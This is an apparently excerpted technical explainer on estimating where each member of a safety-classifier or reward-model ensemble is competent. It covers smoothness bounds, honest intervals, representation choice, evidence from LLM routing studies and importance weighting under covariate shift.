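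The guarantee can be as hard to provide for every possible neighbourhood as for all groups at once, if the collection of neighbourhoods is rich enough. The theorems measure richness by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection can split in every possible way. For all balls in d dimensions, this is d + 1. If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labels, a slightly stricter version of the guarantee again does no better than the crude solution. With 2,000 labels the threshold is 4,002, and balls in a 4,096-dimensional representation exceed it, with a VC dimension of 4,097. Real prompts vary in far fewer directions, so the theorem may not apply to them directly.

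*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data come from several sources, an exact guarantee for each source is also impossible without further assumptions, though an approximate one can hold. Later methods that come closer to a guarantee for each input often do so by adding an assumption. For example, a method by Zhang and Candès, mentioned in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025), requires the scores to follow a mixture distribution.

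### Honest intervals need L in advance

An operator who assumes smoothness must then ask whether they can choose L from the data. Statisticians call a confidence interval honest if its coverage holds for every function in a stated class, such as all functions with L of at most 1. Noack and Rothe (2019), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, contrast this with the weaker guarantee that coverage becomes correct for each function separately as the sample grows. Under the weaker guarantee, coverage can be poor for some functions in the class however large the sample is. The operator has a fixed set of labels and does not know which function is true, so only an honest interval is useful.

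Low proved in 1997 that even when a function is smoother than its class requires, the average length of an honest interval at a given point shrinks no faster as labels accumulate than it would for the roughest function allowed. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2015) puts a number on the possible improvement for a Lipschitz class. Even if competence is constant, in large samples no interval that stays valid for the whole class can be more than about 4.4% shorter on average than the best interval with a fixed length set for the worst case.

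A procedure that estimates L from the labels and then tightens the interval substantially must therefore lose coverage for some functions in the class. One such procedure chooses the neighbourhood size by its performance on the data, then calculates the interval as if that size had been fixed in advance. In Armstrong and Kolesár's simulations, popular automatic rules of this kind produced intervals that missed the true value much too often.

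Armstrong and Kolesár (2016) point out in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* that any method that seems to do without a smoothness bound chooses one implicitly. For example, an operator who reports B's lead as 0.20 ± 0.136, with no allowance for distance, has in effect set the bound L to zero.

With L fixed in advance, the same paper offers a shorter interval than the sum of the bias and sampling allowances. The sum is too cautious because the bias cannot push the estimate up and down at the same time. The shorter interval is

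ĝ(x) ± cv(t) × standard error

where t is the largest possible bias divided by the standard error, and cv(t) is the value that a normal variable with mean t and variance 1 stays within, ignoring its sign, 95% of the time. In the example with L = 1, t is 0.06/0.069 = 0.87 and cv(t) is 2.51. The half-width falls from 0.196 to 0.174, so B's lead is between 0.026 and 0.374. At L = 2 the interval still includes zero.

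Other ways around Low's result require either more assumptions or a weaker guarantee. For example, an operator might assume that a classifier only gets worse as prompts get longer, or accept an interval that is right for most points instead of every point.

### A lower limit from the labels

Labels can show that a proposed L is too small. On ordinary prompts, B's lead is (1,340 − 1,520)/1,600 = −0.1125. On coding prompts it is +0.20. The gap therefore changes by 0.3125 between groups that are on average 0.3 apart. If the Lipschitz condition holds for every pair of prompts, it also holds for the average over all pairs with one prompt from each group, so

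L ≥ 0.3125 / 0.3 = 1.04

Allowing for sampling error in the group averages lowers this limit to about 0.9 with 95% confidence. A value of L = 0.5 for all prompts is therefore too low to defend, while L = 1 is only slightly below the best estimate.

Operators can repeat the calculation for many pairs of groups and take the highest value, but noise makes the result too high. Even if two groups have the same true gap, their measured gaps will differ, and the absolute difference treats that noise as change. Picking the largest of many such differences increases the error. Where smoothness means limited curvature, Armstrong and Kolesár averaged 200 observations at a time and then adjusted the lower limit for noise. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) also averages over neighbouring points, because estimates from single points can be too noisy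 to use.

The lower limit of 1.04 is the gap's average slope over the long distance from ordinary to coding prompts. If the gap changes evenly, the slope is 1.04 throughout. If most of the change takes place over a distance of 0.1, the slope there is about 3. The true L is therefore probably well above the lower limit.

### Finding the value that reverses the decision

Since nobody can measure L from above, the useful figure to report is the value at which the conclusion fails. This is a sensitivity analysis. For the simple error bound, the conclusion that B is ahead fails at

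L = (estimated gap − sampling half-width) / mean distance = (0.20 − 0.136) / 0.06 = 1.07

With the shorter honest interval, it fails at 1.43. The operators then have to argue that L is below that value, which would be hard in this case. The labels already point to 1.04, so a limit of 1.07 requires the gap to change almost evenly between the two groups. A limit of 1.43 gives more room, but L would still exceed it if the whole change took place over a distance of 0.2.

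The table below applies the same calculation to larger numbers of labeled prompts, assuming that their mean distance from the new prompt and the proportions of the members' results stay the same.

| Labels at mean distance 0.06 | Sampling half-width | B's lead fails above L = |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.136 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.096 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 2.20 |
| 400 | 0.048 | 2.53 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.33 |

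With 200 labels, the conclusion would still hold at twice the smoothness bound that the current labels suggest. Extra labels beyond 200 help less, and only labels on inputs closer to the unchecked ones could raise the figure above 3.33.

The system's final decision may be more fragile than the ranking of its members. Under the log-odds rule, the system blocks the prompt only if B's competence is above about 0.78, which leaves only about 0.036 for bias after sampling error. At a mean distance of 0.06, the decision to block is no longer secure once the smoothness bound on B's own competence exceeds 0.6. Reporting only the figure of 1.07 would make the decision look safer than it is.

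#### Arguing that a larger value is implausible

The economists Armstrong and Kolesár defended a smoothness bound when they estimated the advantage of incumbency from 6,558 elections to the US House of Representatives. They compared the Democrats' next result after narrow wins and after narrow losses. Their smoothness constant C limits how far the vote share can depart from a straight line as the winning margin grows. To judge C = 0.05, they calculated how much knowing the true curve could improve predictions over using the straight line. It could reduce squared error by up to 13.6% at a margin of 10 points and up to 71.5% at 20 points. If the curve cannot matter that much, 0.05 is a cautious choice. The lower limit for C estimated from the data was 0.017. The estimated advantage stayed between 5.8 and 7.4 points across all the values of C they tried, from 0.005 to 0.1.

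Armstrong and Kolesár also reanalysed a study which found that help with applying for Head Start, a US preschool programme, reduced child mortality. With an explicit smoothness bound, the effect was much less certain than the study had reported, unless the bound was so tight that it allowed only nearly straight lines.

Operators can translate L in the same way. A value of 1.07 lets B's lead differ by up to 6 points between prompts 0.06 apart and by up to 32 points between prompts 0.3 apart. The operators can read pairs of prompts at those distances and ask whether the members' strengths could differ by more. B's lead could change by far more than 6 points if B flags any prompt containing the word "exploit" and only one of two prompts 0.06 apart contains it. It can help to consider the causes of such changes separately. *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses one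 Lipschitz constant for the true labels and another for how each source votes once the label is fixed.

*Optimized Inference in Regression Kink Designs* (2021) describes a visual check: plot a function that the bound allows, and loosen the bound until the function looks implausibly erratic. It also mentions a rule of thumb that sets the bound by fitting a single polynomial to the data on each side of a threshold. An operator could similarly fit a smooth model of the competence gap and use its steepest slope as L. This L is valid only if the true gap is no rougher than the model, which labels cannot confirm.

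### Weaker forms of smoothness

Requiring one L to hold for every pair of inputs is a strong condition, because a single sharp jump anywhere violates it. Three weaker conditions are easier to defend, but each supports a weaker conclusion.

**Probabilistic Lipschitzness** allows jumps as long as few inputs lie near them. For the competence gap, the condition is that for every L > 0

P(some x′ exists with |g(x) − g(x′)| > L × d(x, x′)) ≤ φ(L)

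where x is a random input from those met in use and φ(L) is the permitted share of exceptions, which falls as L grows. If a new prompt is not an exception, the Lipschitz condition holds between it and all its neighbours, so the usual bias allowance applies. With φ(1) = 0.03, an operator using L = 1 could rely on the error bound for at least 92% of prompts instead of 95%.

Suppose B's lead were −0.1125 on every ordinary prompt and +0.20 on every coding prompt. A prompt would then be an exception if a prompt of the other kind lay closer to it than 0.3125/L. At L = 3.1 that distance is 0.10, so φ(3.1) would be 0.02 if 2% of prompts lay that close to the other kind. Raising L makes exceptions rarer but increases the bias allowance, and at L = 3.1 the 50 labels are no longer enough to rank B above A.

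The condition provides no guarantee for any particular prompt, because nothing shows which prompts are exceptions. Labels cannot put an upper limit on φ, for the same reason they cannot put one on L.

**Piecewise smoothness** allows jumps of any size at known boundaries. Noack and Rothe use such a class for regression discontinuity designs, which estimate a treatment's effect by comparing people just above and just below the cutoff for receiving it. They limit the curvature on each side of the cutoff but not the jump between the sides. An operator could likewise draw a boundary between ordinary and coding prompts. The change from −0.1125 to +0.20 would then not be evidence about L among coding prompts. If L = 0.5 is defensible there, and all 50 neighbours are coding prompts, the total allowance is 0.166 and B's lead is at least 0.034.

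The operator can't use labels from the other side of the boundary, and has to know where the boundary is. In the regression discontinuity case, a published rule sets the cutoff, but if B's competence drops sharply on harmless prompts that contain the word "exploit", the important boundary lies within the coding prompts, and a boundary drawn around all coding prompts will miss it.

**Smoothness of the gap alone** allows each member's competence to change sharply, provided that both change together, as when a prompt is hard for every member. The operator can then choose the better member but cannot set log-odds weights, which depend on how competent each member is. If B leads A by 0.20, their competences could be 0.90 and 0.70, or 0.60 and 0.40. In the first case, the log-odds rule gives B 72% of the total weight. In the second, it gives A a negative weight, so A's vote counts as evidence for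 the opposite verdict.

### Whether average accuracy is enough

The best reply to the impossibility results is that they set a standard no operator needs to meet. A safety system is judged by how often it is right over thousands of prompts, and a rare jump in competence barely affects that rate.

Suppose the system always follows the member with the higher local estimate. When it picks the worse member for a prompt, its chance of being right falls by the size of the true gap, |g(x)|. In that case the estimated and true gaps have opposite signs, so the estimate is wrong by at least |g(x)|. The average loss of accuracy, compared with always picking the better member, is therefore at most the average size of the estimation error. A hidden jump that affects 1% of prompts can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

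A member with a competence of 0.90 everywhere has the same average accuracy as one that is always right at 90% of points and always wrong at the rest. Labels could not separate these two cases, but measuring average accuracy does not require separating them. Operators can therefore measure the average accuracy of the whole weighted system on fresh labels without assuming any value of L. At an accuracy of 90%, 1,000 random prompts would measure it to within about 2 percentage points.

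This reply works for average accuracy, but that is a different target from competence on a particular prompt. Barber's theorem rules out short intervals for competence even though it already averages over new inputs. An operator still needs a smoothness assumption to say that B is probably right about a particular prompt, or to set B's weight from its exact competence there.

An average can also hide a group that the system treats badly. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmless requests for help with security testing, and local weights let B decide them, but B is wrong about all of them. Overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and gains on other coding prompts could easily outweigh that, yet the system refuses every one of these requests. If the 1% are instead dangerous requests that B lets through, they can do great harm even though they are few. The average also holds only for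 the mix of prompts that produced it, and someone who deliberately searches for the rare jumps can make them common.

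## Choosing the representation that decides which inputs are similar

The smoothness bound L limits how much competence can change per unit of distance, so it is defined only once the operators have chosen a representation in which to measure distance. The same classifier, with the same competence on every prompt, can satisfy a low bound in one representation and no finite bound in another.

### Why smoothness depends on the representation

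If f(x) is the vector that represents input x, the Lipschitz condition becomes

|c_m(x) − c_m(x′)| ≤ L × ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Suppose B flags every prompt that contains the word "exploit". One user wants to exploit a flaw on their own server to test it, and another wants to exploit the same flaw on a stranger's server. B wrongly flags the harmless request and correctly flags the dangerous one, so its competence is 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If both requests have the same vector, the right-hand side of the condition is zero and no finite L satisfies it. If their vectors are 0.01 apart, L must be at least 100, which makes the error bound useless.

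Operators can avoid the contradiction by defining competence at a vector as the member's average success over all the inputs that share it. That average may well change smoothly, but it depends on the mix of inputs. If nine in ten of the labelled requests at this vector are dangerous, B's competence there is 0.90. If only half of the requests in use are dangerous, B's competence is 0.50, although B treats each request the same way. A representation that merges inputs with different competence can therefore break the assumption that competence stays the same when the mix changes.

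A representation can have a finite L and still fail to identify relevant neighbours. If every text gets its own random vector with thousands of numbers, all texts are about equally far apart. L is then finite, but the nearest labelled inputs are no more relevant than any others. L also changes with the units of distance, so operators should compare representations using the bias allowance, L × d̄, which doesn't depend on the units. Here d̄ is the mean distance to the neighbours.

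The ideal representation would be a vector listing each member's competence on the input. Every member's Lipschitz constant L would then be at most 1, and an ensemble of two members would need only two dimensions. Nobody has such a vector, but it is a useful standard for real representations, which should keep whatever makes members right or wrong and drop the rest.

### LIGER and local accuracy without labels

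Chen and colleagues tested these ideas in 2022 with LIGER, a system that labels data by combining "weak sources" such as keyword rules. Each source votes for one of two labels or abstains. LIGER divides an embedding space into regions and estimates each source's accuracy in each region.

LIGER has no true labels for this step, so it works out accuracy from how often the sources agree. Let a be a source's accuracy rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. If the sources' errors are independent, the average product of two sources' votes, E, equals the product of their a values. Three sources then give

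a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

For sources that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, a is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The pairwise products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the formula correctly returns 0.8 for the best source. Sources that share errors agree more often than independent sources would, so the formula overestimates their accuracy. Kohli's nine judges shared many errors, so operators who have labels should measure accuracy directly.

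Chen and colleagues split the bound on LIGER's prediction error into a bias term, a variance term and an error that remains even with perfect estimates. The bias satisfies

bias ≤ 2 × D × (K_y + m × K_v + m × K_a)

where D is the average diameter of a region and m is the number of sources. The three K values are Lipschitz constants for the true label, for a source's votes once the label is fixed, and for how often a source abstains. All three depend on the embedding. The variance term grows in proportion to m × s/n, for s regions and n data points.

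Adding regions reduces the bias but increases the variance, and in high dimensions the variance grows faster than the bias shrinks. In 10 dimensions, doubling the number of regions doubles the variance term but shrinks each region's diameter by only about 7%. Consistent with this, LIGER did best with between one and six regions in experiments across six text and video tasks.

LIGER also extends each source's votes to nearby points where the source abstained. The source's rescaled accuracy on those points is at least

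a − (1 + β) × M(r)

where r is the distance over which votes are extended and β is the source's rescaled accuracy near places where the label changes. M(r) is a limit on how often a point with a vote has a point with a different label within distance r, among the points where the source abstained. This is a form of probabilistic Lipschitzness. With a and β both 0.8, an M(r) of 0.05 guarantees that at least 85.5% of the extended votes are right. An M(r) of 0.30 guarantees only 63%.

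Reward models and safety classifiers normally return a verdict on every input, so only the regional accuracies correspond to local competence weights. Using regional accuracies alone instead of pooled ones raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, while extending votes raised them by 13.1. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its scores for each task support this reading.) Regional accuracies raised scores on four tasks and lowered them on two, with a loss of 6.0 points on recognising basketball videos.

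#### Separating identical sentences

One of the six tasks, Spouse, contained the kind of collision that rules out a finite L. The system had to decide whether two people named in a newspaper sentence were married. A sentence that named several people appeared once for each pair, and the right answer could differ between pairs. The embedding model received only the sentence, so all its copies had the same vector.

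Chen and colleagues fixed this by adding a question to the text, asking whether the two people were spouses. F1 was 48.5 without the question, 50.2 with it at the start and 52.2 with it at the end. They also measured how often a point had a neighbour with a different label. Without the question, this rate stayed flat as the distance shrank, because identical vectors had different labels. The embedding was smoothest with the question at the end.

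On the basketball task, too, the smoothest representation gave the best results. True labels changed more smoothly across embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, than across embeddings from two older image models or the raw pixels. But these measurements cover only the labels, and a member's competence can change sharply even where the label stays the same.

### Distance and agreement in routing data

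More recent evidence comes from routers that choose which language model should answer a question. Li defines locality in terms of the usefulness of each model's answers, which combines quality and cost. If two questions are less than δ apart, each model's usefulness on them must differ by less than ε(δ), and ε(0) must be zero. Questions with the same vector must therefore have the same expected usefulness. The plain Spouse embeddings would fail this condition if it were applied to labels.

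To test for locality, Li measured how well the models' scores on one question correlated with their scores on another. This agreement fell as the questions got further apart. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.815 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and −0.875 on GSM, a set of mathematics problems.

Those figures look stronger than they are because Li first grouped the pairs into bins by distance, and averaging within a bin removes most of the variation between individual pairs. Suppose distance explains 1% of the variation in agreement, a correlation of −0.10. If the pairs are sorted into ten bins of 1,000 and their noise is independent, the correlation between the bin averages is about −0.95. The binned result shows that agreement tends to fall with distance, but gives little indication of how well one question's neighbours predict the models' results on it.

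Li's argument for nearest neighbours also depends on a low intrinsic dimension. The estimates were 2 to 28 for text and 13 to 18 for questions with images. The upper end of either range offers little support for local estimates, because the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

Learning a more complex rule from the same vectors barely improves on nearest neighbours. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, the best of the 21 routing methods was 0.06 points more accurate on average than nearest neighbours. When one model was right and another wrong, learned routers ranked the right one higher at most 0.6 percentage points more often than nearest neighbours did.

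Switching between general-purpose text encoders also made little difference. Lu and colleagues tried six, and each method's accuracy typically varied by less than a point across them. Training the encoder for routing helped slightly. Eight learned routers improved by an average of 1.24 points, to 69.38%, with 13 times as many questions, a larger encoder and this extra training. Nearest neighbours reached the same figure with the same questions and the larger encoder, but without the extra training.

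All of these comparisons used test questions similar to the training questions, so they did not measure how a representation performs on a type of question that has no labels.

### Holding out a whole family

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They used two collections of questions, RouterBench and SPROUT, which contain seven and six existing test sets, respectively, that they call families. In the held-out-family test, they removed one family from the labelled data, routed its questions using labels from the others, and repeated this for every family.

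A standard semantic embedding, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, mostly placed questions near others from the same family. Before any family was removed, about 96% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours on RouterBench came from its own family, and 97% on SPROUT. Choosing neighbours at random would have given about 30%. The nearest-neighbour router therefore worked much like a table listing the best model for each topic within each family. It scored only 0.0054 higher than such a table on RouterBench and 0.0065 higher on SPROUT.

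When Torti and colleagues removed a question's family, a single other family supplied, on average, 78.4% of the question's neighbours on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. This would be harmless if that family's results best predicted how the models would compare on the new questions, but across all families and cost settings they did so in only 7 of 91 cases on RouterBench and 21 of 78 on SPROUT. Picking a family at random would have found the best predictor in about 15 and 16 cases, respectively.

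The main score is answer quality, from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for the cost of the answer, averaged over 13 penalty levels. At each penalty level, the fixed alternative always uses the model that did best on the other families at that level.

| Average score on held-out families | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, semantic embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
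| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

With the semantic embedding, choosing a model by its local record did no better than ignoring the question.

#### Hidden states and answer format

The last row of the table uses a different representation. Torti and colleagues passed each question through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions. As the question's vector, they used the model's hidden state (its internal numbers) at layer 21 of 28, taken at the last word fragment. The routing rule stayed the same, so the gain came from the change of representation.

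Layer 21 was chosen after looking at RouterBench results, which could have favoured it. However, on both collections, nearest neighbours had a higher average score with every layer from 15 to 28 than with the semantic embedding. The comparison included only one semantic encoder and one hidden-state model, so other pairs could behave differently.

Part of the gain from using hidden states instead of the semantic embedding came from matching answer format. On RouterBench, the share of neighbours that matched the question in being multiple-choice or free-form rose from 76.4% to 99.9%. On SPROUT it rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. Restricting the semantic embedding to neighbours with the same format recovered about 92% of the gain on RouterBench, but only about 27% on SPROUT. Torti and colleagues have not identified what else the hidden states capture.

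The improvement was also uneven. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the gain on RouterBench. With the semantic embedding, most neighbours had come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while with the hidden states they came mainly from programming tasks and open-ended questions. On SPROUT, the score for MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, fell from 0.550 to 0.515.

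#### Results with cost ignored

The average scores include credit for saving money, which matters little in an ensemble that runs every member anyway. On RouterBench, replacing only the cost estimates with those from hidden states produced about 89% of the improvement. The results with no cost penalty are more relevant to setting competence weights because they measure only answer quality.

| Average answer quality, % | RouterBench, familiar families | RouterBench, held-out families | SPROUT, familiar families | SPROUT, held-out families |
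|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.22 | 79.21 | 84.34 | 84.45 |
| Nearest neighbours, semantic embedding | 79.25 | 79.00 | 86.65 | 80.35 |
| Nearest neighbours, hidden states | 79.52 | 78.54 | 86.76 | 82.43 |

On familiar families, local choices added more than two points on SPROUT and almost nothing on RouterBench. On held-out families, no router that Torti and colleagues tested beat the best single model on either collection, though some matched it on RouterBench.

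Estimates of each model's quality were more accurate with hidden states than with pooled averages. On RouterBench, the mean squared error on held-out families was 0.178 with hidden states, 0.190 with pooled averages and 0.206 with the semantic embedding. On SPROUT, the corresponding errors were 0.161, 0.192 and 0.207. Better estimates may not lead to better choices if they mainly predict which questions are hard for every model. That information doesn't help to pick a model, but it could still improve log-odds weights.

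### Small drops and real gains

Li reached a more favourable conclusion about nearest neighbours on unfamiliar questions. Routers trained on one RouterBench data set and tested on another lost accuracy, but nearest neighbours lost the least. Their score fell by 2.63 points, from 76.54 to 73.91 out of 100, while the score for a form of matrix factorisation fell by 6.67. A plain linear router fell by 3.33 and finished only 0.21 points behind nearest neighbours.

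This is compatible with the findings of Torti and colleagues, because a small drop does not imply a gain over fixed weights, and Li's comparison on unfamiliar data did not include a fixed model. In the table above, nearest neighbours with the semantic embedding lost only a quarter of a point on RouterBench when the family was new, but still finished slightly behind the fixed choice.

Stability when the questions change is a poor reason on its own to choose a method, because a router that ignores the question is stable too. Averaging over more neighbours makes a router depend less on the question. In Li's test, the drop was smaller with 100 neighbours than with 10.

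A method that does worse on new families can still be worth using if those families are rare. On SPROUT, the semantic embedding beat the best single model by 2.31 points on familiar families and trailed it by 4.10 on held-out ones, so it would do better overall if new families made up less than 36% of the questions. With hidden states, the limit would be about 55%. Both limits assume that future families resemble those in the test, which included only six.

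### What routing results can show about reward models and safety classifiers

These four studies address the same problem of predicting whether a model will be right on one input from its record on others, though none tested reward models or safety classifiers. They show that an embedding can group texts by subject and format but miss what determines which model is right. The same could happen in an ensemble of safety classifiers. The nearest-neighbour rule that Mo and colleagues tried with specialist guardrails also did badly on prompts from new sources.

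The size of the gains and losses is much less likely to carry over. Routing pools often contain models of very different strength, so always choosing the strongest is hard to beat. In an ensemble of classifiers with similar overall accuracy, such as 90% and 85%, knowing where each one is strong may help more.

Inputs to safety classifiers could also be harder to represent well. An overcautious classifier can correctly flag nearly every dangerous request on a subject but also wrongly flag nearly every harmless one. An embedding that mainly captures the subject puts the dangerous and harmless requests close together, as with the two requests about exploiting a server.

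An ensemble, however, has information that a router lacks. A router usually has to choose a model before any has answered, and Lu and colleagues suggest that progress may require evidence from the models' attempts, such as partial answers. An ensemble that runs every member has all the verdicts before it sets the weights, and can use them to define the neighbourhood. The "local class accuracy" described earlier is similar, because it counts only neighbours that the classifier gave the same label as the new input. For the overcautious classifier, this would compare a flagged request only with other flagged requests, which would separate the classifier's flags from its passes but not its correct flags from its false alarms.

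### Testing a representation before using it

#### Represent everything the member judges

The representation should include all the information that could change the right verdict. If a safety classifier judges a response in the context of its prompt, the vector should represent both. If it represented only the prompt, a refusal and a set of dangerous instructions answering the same prompt would share a vector, as the copies of a sentence did in the Spouse task. If several safety policies are in use, the vector should also represent the relevant policy.

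A reward model's competence is how well it chooses between two responses to the same prompt, so the representation of each input needs to include the prompt and both responses. One option is to embed the prompt with each response separately, then combine the average of the two vectors with their absolute difference. The result is the same if the responses are swapped. The difference also shows how far apart the responses are, which matters because two nearly identical responses are often harder to rank than a good answer and an obviously bad one.

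Operators can look for information missing from the representation by listing the closest pairs of labelled inputs where a member was right on one and wrong on the other. Some of these pairs will occur by chance, since a member with a steady competence of 0.90 gives different results on 18% of pairs. But if the two inputs in a pair keep differing in some visible way, such as who owns the server, the representation probably leaves out something important.

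#### Measure locality on individual inputs

Operators can test whether neighbours predict the result on each labelled input, instead of correlating bin averages. For each input, they set aside its label and the labels of any close rewordings, then estimate the competence gap from the remaining neighbours. They compare this estimate with the observed result, scored +1, −1 or 0 as in the error bound. The average squared error should be lower than the error from using the pooled gap for every input.

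Useful local differences can look very weak in this test. In the running example, suppose the members disagree in correctness on 16% of ordinary prompts and 28% of coding prompts. Using the pooled gap of −0.05 for every prompt gives a mean squared error of 0.1815. Using the true gap for each type, −0.1125 for ordinary prompts and +0.20 for coding prompts, reduces the error by only 8.6%, to 0.1659. But choosing A for ordinary prompts and B for coding prompts would raise accuracy from 90% to 94%.

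The number of neighbours also affects the result, because estimating a gap from k labels adds about 0.1659/k to the error.

| Estimate of the gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Pooled gap | 0.1815 |
| 7 neighbours of the same type | 0.1896 |
| 50 neighbours of the same type | 0.1692 |
| True gap for each type | 0.1659 |

With seven neighbours, the local estimate looks worse than the pooled one, even though every neighbour is of the right type. It does better only with 11 or more, so operators should try several neighbourhood sizes before rejecting a representation.

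#### Hold out whole families

Randomly splitting the labelled inputs tests a representation only on familiar kinds of input. To test it on new kinds, operators can group them by source, subject, language or type of attack, and hold out one group at a time. They should set both the local and the pooled weights from the remaining groups, so that neither has an advantage.

In the running example, local weights do well on a random split because coding prompts have other coding prompts as neighbours. If the operators hold out all 400 coding prompts, only ordinary prompts remain, and A has the better record on those. Both local and pooled records then favour A, which is right on 70% of the coding prompts. The gain from 90% to 94% was real, but it depended on having labels for coding prompts.

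The choices of neighbourhood size, hidden layer and representation can all overfit. Operators should make them by holding out groups in turn within the training data, then test the final choice on a group not used to make it. Torti and colleagues did this for most of their routers' settings.

#### Compare with pooled weights, group by group

A representation should be judged by comparing the ensemble's final verdicts under local weights with those under pooled weights on the same inputs. Comparing two local methods can show which representation is better, but both may be worse than pooled weights.

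Operators should report the score for each held-out group as well as the average, because one large group can dominate the average. On RouterBench, moving from the semantic embedding to hidden states raised the average score by 0.039 when every question counted equally and by 0.063 when every family did. Torti and colleagues' confidence intervals cover only the choice of questions within these families. They don't cover uncertainty about which families will appear next, which more questions from the same families would not reduce.

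If local weights win on random splits but lose on held-out groups, the representation is useful only where similar labelled inputs exist. One compromise is to weight whole groups instead of individual neighbours. Torti and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how much each question resembled each known family, then averaged each model's record over those families, weighted by resemblance. With the semantic embedding, this scored 0.7006 on RouterBench's held-out families and 0.7603 on SPROUT's, ahead of both nearest neighbours and a proximity-weighted router. When cost was ignored, however, it only tied with the best single model on RouterBench and scored 3.5 points below it on SPROUT.

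## Adjusting for a changed mix of inputs

Holding out a whole family tests what happens when prompts resemble none of the labelled ones. More often, the kinds of prompt stay the same but their proportions change. This milder change can be enough to make pooled weights favour the wrong member. Operators can correct for it without new labels, as long as each member is still as accurate as before on each input.

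### Covariate shift

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the population that supplied the labels, and q(x) its probability in use. Covariate shift means that q differs from p while competence stays the same:

P(m is right | x) = c_m(x) under both p and q, for every input x

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, define covariate shift in the same way for labels, with one function giving the chance of each label at each input in both populations. If that is true and the members do not change, their competence at any given input cannot change.

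A member's overall accuracy is its competence averaged over the mix, so it does change:

accuracy on the labelled mix = Σ p(x) c_m(x)

accuracy in use = Σ q(x) c_m(x)

In the running example, coding prompts make up 20% of the labelled set. Suppose they rise to 60% of the prompts in use. A's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80. B's rises from 0.85 to 0.40 × 0.8375 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.875. A led B by 5 points on the labelled set and now trails it by 7.5 points, although neither classifier has changed.

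### Importance weighting

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns an average over the new mix into an average over the old one:

Σ q(x) c_m(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × c_m(x)

The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. With n labelled inputs, the estimate of accuracy in use is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) a_m,i

where a_m,i is again 1 if the member was right on input i and 0 if it was wrong. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls this the classical solution and credits it to Shimodaira (2000). The estimate is unbiased if the weights are correct.

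In the example, each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3. A was right on 1,520 ordinary and 280 coding prompts, so its estimate is (0.5 × 1,520 + 3 × 280)/2,000 = 0.80. The same calculation for B gives 0.875. Both estimates match the true values. The operators needed to know the share of coding prompts in use, but they didn't need any new labels.

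That share is easy to measure. Sorting 1,000 recent prompts into ordinary and coding would estimate it to within about 3 percentage points, and the coding weight to within about 0.15. Weights that depend on a whole embedding are harder to estimate. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish labelled inputs from inputs in use, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability s of coming from use, the input's weight is s/(1 − s), so a probability of 0.75 means a weight of 3.

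Pooled weights corrected for the new mix are still the same for every input. With accuracies of 0.80 for A and 0.875 for B, the log-odds rule gives B 58% of the total weight. The disputed coding prompt from the example then gets a combined probability of 0.49, so the system lets it through, whereas local weights would block it. On the new mix, following A on ordinary prompts and B on coding prompts is right 92% of the time, compared with 87.5% for always following B.

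### What reweighting costs in labels

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it leans on fewer labels. In the example, 400 coding prompts carry 60% of the total weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the average weight is 1 and its variance is d₂ − 1, where d₂ is the average squared weight on the labelled mix. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of labels by d₂ to get the effective sample size:

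d₂ = 0.80 × 0.5² + 0.20 × 3² = 2

effective sample size = 2,000/2 = 1,000

So the 2,000 labels give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 1,000 labels drawn from the new mix. The exact figure depends on where a member's results vary most. With 1,600 ordinary and 400 coding prompts, the labels are equivalent to about 830 for estimating A's accuracy and 1,160 for B's, because A's results vary more on the coding prompts, which make up most of the new mix.

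Cortes and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any member. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ weighted error rate + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2d₂ ln(1/δ)/n)

where M is the largest weight. With M = 3, d₂ = 2, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 8.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 if the mix had not changed. The bound is cautious, but it shows which quantities matter. A single very large weight does limited harm through M if few inputs have it. A large d₂ does more.

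Weights can also have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues consider labelled and target inputs that follow bell curves around the same point, with a standard deviation of 1 for the labelled inputs and 10 for the target. The labelled inputs cover the centre of the target, but a few lie far out, where target inputs are much more common than labelled ones. The largest weight grows almost in proportion to the number of labels, so collecting more labels doesn't dilute it. In a two-dimensional simulation where the labelled inputs were 0.3 times as spread out as the target, a classifier trained with importance weights was wrong nearly half the time after 5,000 labels. It learned quickly when the labelled inputs were 0.75 times as spread out.

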